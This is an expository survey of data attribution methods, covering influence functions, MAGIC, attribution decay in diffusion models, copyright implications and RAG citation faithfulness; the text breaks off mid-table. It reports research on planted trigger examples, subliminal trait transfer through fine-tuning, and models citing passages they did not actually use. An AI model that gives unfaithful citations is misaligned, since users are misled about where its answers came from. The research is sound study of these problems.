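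Sometimes the training data depends on what the model has already learned. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and learns from the rewards, so an early reward affects which answers it tries later. To measure that reward's effect, researchers can replay the recorded data without it, or let the altered model generate new data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) gives an example in which the two methods yield effects with opposite signs. It also proves that, in general, replaying recorded data cannot determine the effect of letting the model generate new data, however much computing power is available. That effect can be determined from the recorded data if the model influences its later data only through its own choices, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the record covers the choices that the altered model would make.

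### What TRAK keeps and loses

Park and colleagues introduced TRAK in 2023 to make attribution practical for large models. It treats the network as a linear function of its weights near their final values. It then uses random projection to compress each gradient from *d* numbers, one per weight, to a much smaller set of *k* numbers, and applies a standard formula for the effect of leaving out one training example.

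In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each step of TRAK adds. The leave-one-out formula adds almost none, but the linear approximation adds an error about as large as the influence itself, so TRAK's exact ranking can't be trusted. The approximation still separates related examples from unrelated ones, because the related ones have much more influence.

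Compression can destroy that separation. Keeping *k* of *d* dimensions multiplies the scores of related examples by roughly *k*/*d*, but those of unrelated examples by only about the square root of *k*/*d*. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions therefore cuts the scores of related examples to about a quarter and those of unrelated examples to about half. Tong and colleagues simulated this with a model of 200 parameters, comparing test points that were identical to a training point with test points that were independent of it. They divided the 5th percentile of the scores for identical pairs by the 95th percentile of the scores for independent pairs. A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

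| Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| TRAK without compression | 1.49 |
| TRAK keeping half the dimensions | 1.11 |
| TRAK keeping a quarter | 0.89 |
| TRAK keeping a tenth | 0.42 |

TRAK can therefore support a claim that certain examples mattered much more than most, as long as the compression is not too severe. It can't reliably rank two influential examples. The main theorems assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, and the opposite case remains largely open.

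### Checking predictions against retraining

Retraining once for every example costs too much, but retraining a few dozen times may not. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses this to test an attribution method. Researchers remove a random subset of the training data, often 1 per cent, retrain, and record the loss on a test example. They repeat this with other subsets. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its predictions for the examples removed:

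predicted change(*S*) = Σ<sub>*i* in *S*</sub> (predicted effect of removing example *i*)

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. Suppose a method predicts that removing four subsets will raise the loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and retraining shows increases of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03. The method ranks the last two subsets in the wrong order, so its LDS is 0.8. Its predictions are roughly ten times too large, but this doesn't affect the LDS, which compares only ranks.

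MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, scores far higher than earlier methods. It fixes all the randomness in training, then calculates the influence function for the entire run instead of approximating it from the finished model. It starts with the gradient of the final loss and works backwards through every training step, recording how much each example in that step contributed and how the earlier weights affected the later ones.

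When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets from the training data of an image classifier, MAGIC's predictions of the model's losses correlated at 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Google's Gemma-2B language model, which they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. So at least some effects of removing training data can be predicted almost perfectly, and the poor results of earlier methods don't show that such predictions are impossible.

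Explaining many outputs with MAGIC still takes a lot of computation, because each one requires three to five times as much as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by working backwards from weighted combinations of outputs. A few well-chosen combinations let them estimate the influences on all the outputs at once, with some loss of accuracy.

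A high LDS shows that a method predicts changes in the model's loss well, but not that it predicts changes in the answer. LDS is also a weak test of overdetermination, as when two web pages state the same fact and either would have been enough to teach it. Removing a random 1 per cent of the data takes out both pages only about once in 10,000 tries, so a method could score both at zero and still have an almost perfect LDS. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as the share of data removed grows towards 20 per cent, because it extends a straight line from the point where no data is missing.

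MAGIC's results don't automatically carry over to models trained from scratch, either. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, and tested them on 200 arithmetic problems of a kind missing from the training data. When they applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps, the gradients grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10<sup>52</sup> over the run, and 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting gradient growth kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, which is not clearly better than chance.

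MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. In a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four windows of 100 steps each. These scores apply only to the effect of the examples in each window on a partly trained model, not to the effect of earlier data.

The rankings were also specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the rankings of the same blocks of text had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 with the originals. Broader patterns did repeat. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Deleting all the worked examples over a longer stretch of training left the model unable to solve any of the 200 problems, while deleting the same amount of random text left it solving 148. The worked examples had the same layout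 as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly for the format. For one model, then, attribution may identify particular blocks, but a general claim about what teaches arithmetic has to be about kinds of data. (Whether any single example still matters as the training set grows is a separate question.)

### Influence without resemblance

Searching the training data for text that resembles the output can misidentify the examples that caused it. Koh and Liang showed how on a simple task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the formula, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to harm it. When they included it, many of the 7s were harmful. Those 7s had the right label but were so different from the test image, by the model's measure, that they made the model less likely to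 call it a 7.

Li and colleagues' planted examples posed a similar problem for language models, because the training data also contained harmless decoys that used the same triggers in other contexts and gave the right answers. A method that compares the model's internal activity on two texts picked out 21 per cent of the decoys, about twice as many as random selection did. TracIn, measuring the score for the wrong answer, picked out 0.1 per cent.

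*Fact tracing* is the search for the training text from which a model learned a fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared influence methods, including its new method TrackStar, with a text search called BM25. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It found more passages that state the fact, but a passage can state a fact without having contributed to the model's output. If an influence method scores other text higher, either its scores are wrong or the model learned the fact partly from that text.

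In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test influence methods. They trained one small language model on a full body of text and another on the same text with all the sentences that had a certain property removed. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences had taught it, at least as a group. The researchers then checked how many of those sentences were among the ten that each influence method ranked highest.

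The best methods did well on some points of grammar and badly on others. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences had the right construction. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent. BM25 reached 100 per cent on reflexive pronouns, but this was an easy test for a text search, because the right and wrong versions of each test sentence differ by a word such as "himself", which it can look up.

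Facts were harder to trace. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and only 26 per cent did for a model trained on Wikipedia. With one method, 66 per cent of that model's top sentences mentioned only one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These low figures don't prove that the methods failed. A sentence that mentions only Paris may have helped the model learn which words go with Paris, and for less common names the researchers had removed such sentences too. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it may help teach a model to expect "himself" after "the boy hurt". The experiment removed whole groups of sentences, so it shows that a group mattered but not which sentences in it did. Removing the sentences about a fact often made no difference. On facts with enough support in the training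 text, the Wikipedia model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent.

Training data can strongly affect a behaviour that it has no visible connection to. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported what they called *subliminal learning*. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

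Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also demonstrated it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the numbers can also make traits related to the teacher's more likely. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

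Even if the effect occurs only under some kinds of fine-tuning, it shows that a search for similar text can miss the cause completely. A search of the student's original training data for "cats" would find many passages by people who love them. But the student had already been trained on those passages when fine-tuning on a list of numbers changed its answer.

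## Does any single training example still matter when the training set is large?

The student model that came to favour cats had trained on many sequences of numbers, and deleting one of them would probably have made no difference. But people often ask about parts of the training data that small, such as one photograph or one artist's work. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much such a small part matters as the training set grows. They studied diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They found that with enough training data, you can often leave out any one image, or everything by any one artist, and still get nearly the same picture.

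### Removing an image without retraining

Dai and Gifford's largest training set had 162,770 images, so testing each one by retraining would have taken 162,770 new models. They instead built what they call a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models trained on different but overlapping parts of the data. At each step, every model predicts what the image would look like without the noise, and the ensemble averages these predictions. To remove a training image, the researchers switch off every model that trained on it. None of the remaining models trained on that image, so the removal is exact, whereas an influence function only estimates the effect of removing it.

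The components have to overlap in the right way, or removing one image would remove others too. Here is an arrangement for six images and four components:

| Image | Components that train on it | Components left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| E | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| F | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

No two images have the same pair of components. If we remove the components trained on A, components 3 and 4 remain, and together they were trained on all five other images. The number of images this method can handle grows very fast as components are added. With 20 components, and each image in 10 of them, there are 184,756 combinations, more than enough for the largest training set.

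After switching off the components, the researchers generate the image again from the same starting noise and the same prompt, if there was one. They repeat this for every unit of training data, where a unit can be one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. The *counterfactual radius* of the original image *y* is the largest change that any of these omissions causes:

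CR(*y*) = max over *i* of *d*(*y*, *y*<sub>−*i*</sub>)

Here *y*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the image generated without unit *i*, and *d* measures how different two images are. One of their ensembles was trained on public-domain art by 744 artists, so each picture it made has 744 altered versions, each generated without one artist's work. The picture's radius is its distance from the most different version. A small radius means that no single artist's work made much difference to the picture.

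### How the effect shrinks

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, paintings and photographs of celebrities. They measured the radius for 25 to 100 generated images per ensemble, comparing images pixel by pixel and, with a network called OpenCLIP, by content. The average radius fell as the training set grew, which they call *attribution decay*. The decline roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the training set shrank the radius by about the same proportion. On a logarithmic scale, training set size accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the pixel measure and 59 per cent in the content measure.

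The unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, a person in six and an artist in two. For all three kinds of unit, the radius was clearly smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. The evidence is weakest for artists, because the two ensembles drew on different collections, one of 1,336 works and the other of 50,000, and so differed in more than size.

Several other things could have produced the decay, and Dai and Gifford ran a test for each:

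| Possible explanation | Test | Training set sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles behave unlike ordinary models | Retrain 1,282 ordinary models from scratch | 256 and 1,024 digits |
| One image is a smaller share of a larger set | Split the data into 96 units, so that each removal takes out about 1 per cent | 256 to 8,192 digits |
| Models see each image fewer times in a larger set | Make the same number of passes through the data | 10,627 and 162,770 faces |
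| Models without prompts are a special case | Generate images from text prompts | 712 to 162,770 faces |

The radius fell significantly in every test. In the test with 96 units, leaving out about 85 of 8,192 digits changed the generated image less than leaving out about three of 256, though each is about 1% of the data. So the radius doesn't fall only because a smaller share of the data is removed.

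The retraining test matters because averaging many components could dilute the influence of any one image. The test confirms that influence also decays in ordinary models, but only for training sets of up to 1,024 small pictures of digits. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also compared the two methods. For each of 1,024 generated images, it checked whether the eight training images whose removal had the most effect included any of the eight that looked most similar to the generated image. They did in 272 cases with an ensemble and 283 with retrained models, against about 159 expected by chance. The two methods gave similar results on this measure, but nobody has compared them on a large training set.

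These tests show that the radius shrinks, but not that it becomes negligible. A power law approaches zero without reaching it, and because of small random differences, two runs almost never produce exactly the same colour image. Dai and Gifford looked for a radius of exactly zero by training an ensemble on digits in pure black and white. Of 3,731 images it generated, 14 stayed identical in every pixel whichever training image they left out. That is about 0.4 per cent, so the word "often" in the paper's title must refer to images that barely change. Whether a barely changed image counts as the same output depends on how "same" is defined, as with the answers about the moon's diameter.

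### Attribution by resemblance

The simplest way to attribute a generated picture is to find the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this method by removing the closest match and generating the picture again. If the new picture still resembles the removed image more than any other, the model didn't need that image to produce the resemblance, so Dai and Gifford count the attribution as false.

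They also have to allow for changes that have nothing to do with the removed image. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of pictures whose closest match stays the same after removing the matched unit, and *p*<sub>2</sub> the share for which it stays the same after removing some other unit at random. Then

false attribution rate = *p*<sub>1</sub> / *p*<sub>2</sub>

If the match stays the same for 60 per cent of pictures in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, the rate is 75 per cent. The formula assumes that unrelated changes are about equally common whether or not the attribution was correct.

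The rate was higher for ensembles with more training data. It rose almost steadily, though at different speeds, in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on pictures of clothing. Two generated pictures illustrate the difference. An ensemble trained on 1,336 works made a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and leaving out Campin's works changed the picture significantly. An ensemble trained on 50,000 works made a picture that most resembled *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones, and leaving out everything by Jones hardly changed it.

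A "false" attribution in this sense can still be partly right. Removing a painting from the training set may make the picture less like it, even if it remains the closest match. The training set may also contain imitations of the painting, any one of which could preserve the resemblance. The false attribution rate therefore measures how often the closest match was unnecessary, though it may still have contributed.

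### From "no single one" to "none of them"

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai explains why he calls such images unattributable. He argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to that piece. If the same is true of every other piece when it alone is removed, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

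This is correct if attributing an image to a source means that the source was necessary. But the sources could still have had an effect together, as we saw with two documents that each gave the year a museum opened, and the same can happen with thousands of sources. Suppose 1,000 training portraits each count as a vote on whether a generated figure should wear a hat, and the vote is 600 to 400 in favour. Removing any one portrait doesn't change the result, but removing 201 of the 600 in favour does, and there are more than 10<sup>160</sup> ways to choose those 201. The hat depends on the training data, but there is no unique set of portraits to name as its source.

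*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) suggests that real training data can be this redundant. The researchers trained two diffusion models on sets of celebrity faces with no image in common, then generated images from both, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 faces each, the models reproduced faces from their own training sets. With 1,000, they made distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any face in either set.

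So even replacing all 100,000 training images with others made almost no difference. The faces in the first set probably still played a part in producing the picture, since a model trained on no faces couldn't have made it. Either set was enough, and both contained the same kind of image. Dai accepts a version of this point in an interview with Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. He says the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew every work.

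Removing a single unit of training data has almost no effect on the image. Measuring that effect takes little computation with the ensemble, so the remaining obstacle is the lack of a unique source. The MIT article makes the broader claim that the connection between an image and its training data has itself disappeared, and that better tools wouldn't find it. But *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* acknowledges that it doesn't consider removing several sources together, and the 2026 paper also limits its conclusion to single units.

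Dai and Gifford conjecture that redundancy explains the decay. If many training images contain the features that matter to a model, others can stand in for any one that is missing. This could be tested by deleting duplicate images, which developers often do so that models memorize less. If the conjecture is right, the remaining images should matter more.

### Rare subjects, copied images and language models

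Some commercial image generators train on about a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble was trained on. If the decay continues at that scale, the average image will matter even less. But if redundancy is the cause, the total number of images is only a rough guide to how much any one of them matters. A billion images may include a million sunsets and three photographs of a particular village chapel. A generated sunset would hardly depend on any one photograph, while a generated picture of the chapel might depend heavily on one of the three.

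Large models also sometimes copy their training images. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which models trained on around a billion images produced near-identical copies at a rate of roughly one in a million. They accept that such an output can be attributable, and suggest that companies could screen outputs by keeping only those with a small radius.

That screening could miss some copies. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) cites evidence that duplicates in the training data contribute significantly to memorization. If a photograph appears in the training set fifty times, removing one file leaves 49 others, and the model may still reproduce the photograph. The radius would then be small because the model had so many duplicates to learn from. Treating all fifty files as one unit would solve the problem, but someone would have to find them all first.

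Whether a model copies its training images also depends on how long it trains. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) repeated the experiment with separate sets of faces, using only 2,048 images for each model. Early in training, the two models generated nearly identical pictures, but with further training they began to copy their own training images. The size of the training set therefore isn't enough to show that an output doesn't depend on any single image.

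Nobody yet knows whether language models show the same decay. Dai and Gifford think it likely, because redundancy is a property of the data, not the type of model. An experiment on a Wikipedia model fits that view: removing sentences about a fact from its training text usually reduced accuracy only a little. Direct tests of single omissions have been small. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the removal of 50 examples, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. It repeated the training with 50 different seeds to average out randomness, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

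*STRIDE* (2026) reports that on several datasets, a small fraction of the training examples accounts for most of the influence. This is compatible with attribution decay. One per cent of a billion examples is ten million, and each of those could have far more influence than a typical example but still too little to change an output by itself.

### Removing whole groups

If single images rarely matter, researchers can ask about larger groups, such as an artistic style. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, estimate what a model would do without a group by using machine unlearning, a short round of further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They then compare how well the two models account for a generated image *x*:

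score of group *k* = ELBO(*x*, full model) − ELBO(*x*, model with *k* unlearned)

The ELBO stands in for the probability a model gives to an image, because that probability is too slow to calculate repeatedly. A high score means the image became much less likely without the group.

Murata and colleagues checked these scores against models they had retrained, leaving out one group each time. In the first experiment, the groups were the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as ships and dogs. In the second, they were 16 of the 60 artistic styles the researchers had used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The table gives the share of generated images for which each method's top group matched the top group from retraining.

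| Method | Object classes | Artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Similarity to the group's images | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Picking at random | 10% | about 6% |

GUDA took about two hours on the object classes, compared with 208 hours for retraining. Its results match retraining often enough to be useful, but on styles it still ranked a different group first more than half the time. The test also measures only which group ranks first, and some group always will, even if removing it would hardly change the picture. In the style experiment, the retrained models started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion, so the missing style was left out only of the fine-tuning.

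In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) look for influential images without defining the groups in advance. Their method, MUCS, makes the model unlearn the generated picture, then finds the training images on which the model's error has risen by the largest proportion. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that those images caused the picture, so they test this by removing the images and retraining the model.

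Researchers tested MUCS by removing, for each of 20 generated pictures, the 2 per cent of the training set that it ranked highest, up to 40 per cent of the data in total. They retrained the model from scratch, generated the pictures again from the same noise, and compared the changes with those caused by removing random images. A score of 0.5 means the chosen images mattered no more than random ones, and 1 means removing them always changed the picture more. MUCS averaged 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on paintings and 0.76 on a varied set of captioned photographs. Choosing images by similarity in content, measured with the network CLIP, gave 0.66, 0.65 and 0.72.

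The pictures remained very similar to the originals after a random 40 per cent of the images were removed. This agrees with Dai and Gifford's results, and the example of the portraits with hats suggests a reason. Removing 400 portraits at random would leave the vote at about 360 to 240 for the hat, but removing 201 that favour the hat is enough to reverse it. A method can therefore find a group of images that matters even when no single image in it matters alone. On CIFAR-10, 2 per cent is 1,000 images, and the test doesn't establish that all of them were needed or that no other group would have worked as well.

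Dai and Gifford point out that most new attribution methods succeed on tests like this, which remove a large part of the data. Such results can't support a claim about one image. Summing the scores of individual images can also give the wrong total for a group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) gives the example of two near-duplicates that each look highly influential, even though adding both to the training set has about the same effect as adding one.

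### What this means for copyright claims

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) explains that in the United States, someone who alleges copying must prove that the defendant had access to the original and that the new work is substantially similar to it. Creating a similar work independently is legal. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", and Dai told Yavuz that a company could remove a copyrighted image and show that the output stays the same.

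Showing that a model would produce a similar output without a particular work in its training set would not prove that the output owes nothing to that work. Yavuz raises the case of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called the scenario speculative, but said that a model trained without the painting might still generate something like it if the data contained traces of it, such as parodies. The resemblance would then still come from Hockney's painting, but indirectly. Cohen quotes an argument by the legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that it is no defence to say you would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else.

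A more relevant comparison would remove the work along with everything derived from it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with one trained without any data that gives access to the work, and Cohen develops the idea further. For *A Bigger Splash*, someone would have to find all the parodies and photographs of the painting and exclude them from the second model's training data. Cohen thinks assembling tens of thousands of items, no two derived from the same copyrighted work, is feasible but expensive, and that doing so for a dataset large enough to train a major model from scratch is "hopeless".

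Artists who rely on resemblance also have a problem, because the training image most similar to an output may not have been needed to produce it. Grimmelmann, quoted in the MIT article, expects courts will need other ways to tell copying from coincidence. Whether a company was entitled to train on the works doesn't depend on tracing any particular output.

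## Can a system name the documents and earlier steps its output depended on?

A fetched document's effect on a chatbot's answer is much easier to test than a training example's, because leaving the document out of the context takes only one more run. Many systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also cite a document for each claim. As in the Berlin example, a citation may be correct because the document supports the claim, but it isn't faithful unless the document also helped produce the claim.

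Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since a document fetched afterwards can't have affected the answer. If the model writes the citations itself with the passages in its input, they may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

### Moving a citation with a few words

A faithful citation shouldn't change when irrelevant text is added to another document, as long as the answer stays the same. In 2024 Wallat and colleagues used this to test Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained for RAG. They took a short phrase from a statement the model had given a citation for, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases if they had chosen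 that document at random, 57 per cent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent if the model had already cited it for something else.

Such figures need a control, because a model may cite a document even without the pasted words. Khan and Bhuyan added one in their smaller replication. When they pasted words into passages that the model already cited for another sentence, the model cited 79 to 90 per cent of those passages somewhere in its new answer, but it cited all of them when nothing was pasted in. With the pasted words, it cited 11 to 20 per cent for the claim in question. Without the pasted words, it cited none of the passages it had not cited before, so the words account for all of the 9 to 15 per cent that it cited on Wikipedia-based questions. On a set of web pages, the rate was only 3 per cent.

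In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

The citation evidently followed the wording, but this doesn't show that the answer came from the model's memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following their prompt, which told it to use only the passages, since the pasted words were in the passage it cited. They haven't checked by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

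Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably more faithful, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. The result is still unsurprising because the rewards didn't depend on which passage an agent cited.

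### Changing the fact instead of the citation

A more direct test is to change a fact in the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if the model repeated the original.

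For example, when the passages were changed to say that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, the model still wrote 1037 and cited two of them. In another case it followed the altered passages and wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. The citation for that answer is faithful by this test, even though the date is absurd.

| Model | Weights | Claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
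| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

The four largest models attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. Abbas and colleagues cite a compatible finding from *How Do LLMs Cite?*, which examined the internals of a single model and found that shallow rules produced its citations in parallel with the answer.

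These rates are well below Wallat and colleagues' 57 per cent, partly because the two tests measure different failures. A model that takes its answer from one passage and cites another would fail the pasting test but pass this one. The rates also depend on small details of the test. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

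The rate also depends on the false value chosen. For that model, it was 4.6 per cent when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, and a model that does so may well have relied on the passage when the passage was right. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false value but also gave the true one and noted in its answer that the source seemed wrong.

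The test therefore measures which source the model follows when the passages and its memory disagree. When they agree, as they normally do, either may have been enough to produce the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the value without any passages for 220 claims, but it still followed the altered passages in 191 of them.

Developers would like to catch unfaithful citations without altering documents and rerunning the model. When the passage and the model's memory agree, checking whether the passage supports the claim can't show which one the claim came from. Abbas and colleagues tried automatic checkers on altered passages that contradicted every claim that came from memory, which should have made the task easier. The checkers still did about as well as guessing, so they were also failing to detect changed numbers.

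The best method compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it ranked the claim from memory as more suspicious about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But claims from memory are rare, so at most 45 per cent of the claims it ranked most suspicious came from memory. Flagging those claims would have cast doubt on more sound citations than unsound ones.

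### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, measures how much each part of the context contributed to a response by removing parts at random. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context into *n* pieces, such as sentences.
2. Toss a coin for each piece to decide whether to keep it (*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1) or remove it (*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0).
3. Compute the probability that the model would give to its original response with only the kept pieces. The model doesn't have to write anything new.
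4. Repeat this with new coin tosses, typically a few dozen to a few hundred times.
5. Find the weights that best fit the results:

log-odds of the original response ≈ *b* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>

The weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score for piece *i*. The fitting procedure also penalizes large weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. If only a few pieces matter, this lets ContextCite use far fewer runs than there are combinations of pieces.

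The formula adds up separate effects, so it can't represent one document substituting for another. In the museum example, we can score the output as 1 for the right year and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty, the best-fitting weight for a document is the average output when it is present minus the average when it is absent. If only one document states the year, its weight is 1. If two do, either one matters only when the coin toss has removed the other, so each gets 1/2. If *k* documents state the year, each gets (1/2)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, which is 1/8 for four. The penalty may reduce these weights to zero, even though removing all four documents would change the answer.

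Two documents that are both needed also get 1/2 each, so these weights leave the same tie between OR and AND as Shapley values.

Such copies are common in long documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that says 92 per cent of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. That number appears in a chart on page 7, in the text beside it, and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34. In one set of questions about long documents, about a fifth of the questions required a fact that also appeared outside the place annotators had marked. Human reviewers found that the search for copies had missed some, so the true share may be nearer a third.

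Yuan and colleagues then masked the facts on the page. The table shows how many of each model's correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked only the marked place, and when they masked every copy of the fact they knew of.

| Model | Marked place masked | Every known copy masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

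For 41 to 56 per cent of the answers, masking only the marked place made the document seem irrelevant, but masking all the copies made the answer wrong. Masking random areas of the same size had a much smaller effect. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), and Yuan and colleagues chose only answers for which a copy was present.

They also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. When a fact had no copies, the best-ranked block of text containing it had an average rank of 2.7. When it had copies, the marked block ranked 13th, with about a third of the score. The copies' combined score was about the same as a single block's score when there were no copies, so ContextCite had split the credit among them. ContextCite also did no better than guessing in Abbas and colleagues' test of whether a claim came from memory, which it was not designed to detect.

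Treating all the copies as one source solves part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic search for copies, and masking what it found had 78 per cent of the additional effect of masking the annotated copies. This establishes that the answer depended on the fact being somewhere in the document. But the fact has no unique source there and, as with the two museum documents, removals alone can't identify which copy the model used.

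### A definition of when credit is due

A system could credit documents as it writes, rather than scoring them afterward, under a rule that guarantees it leaves out nothing important. Livni and colleagues proposed such a rule, counterfactual credit attribution (CCA), in 2024. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) applies it to language models that draw on a set of documents.

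The system outputs a text together with a list of the documents it credits. For each document, it must either always give credit or meet the following condition. Take only the runs in which the document went uncredited, and let *P* be the distribution of outputs in those runs. Let *Q* be the distribution when the document was never available. For every set of outputs *E*,

*P*(*E*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × *Q*(*E*) + δ  and  *Q*(*E*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × *P*(*E*) + δ

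If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical. A positive ε lets probabilities differ by a factor, and a positive δ allows a small absolute difference. The rule comes from differential privacy, which requires this closeness for every item of data, whereas CCA requires it only for uncredited items. A system could satisfy the rule by crediting everything, so the aim is to satisfy it while crediting as few items as possible.

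The rule gives a sensible answer when two documents, A and B, each state the museum's opening year. If only B were available, the system would have to credit B, because it couldn't give the year without it. The definition counts credits as part of the output, so if both are available and the system doesn't credit A, its output must be the same as if A didn't exist, which means it must credit B. The same holds with A and B exchanged. The system therefore has to credit at least one of them but may choose which, so one of the two publishers could go unpaid.

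Language models write one token at a time, so the obvious way to build such a system is to satisfy the rule for each token and then credit every document that any token credited. Cohen and Zhang prove that this can fail, using a model with one document and two tokens, *a* and *b*:

| Text so far | Next token with the document | Next token without it |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | *a* with probability *p*, *b* with probability 1 − *p*, no credit | the same |
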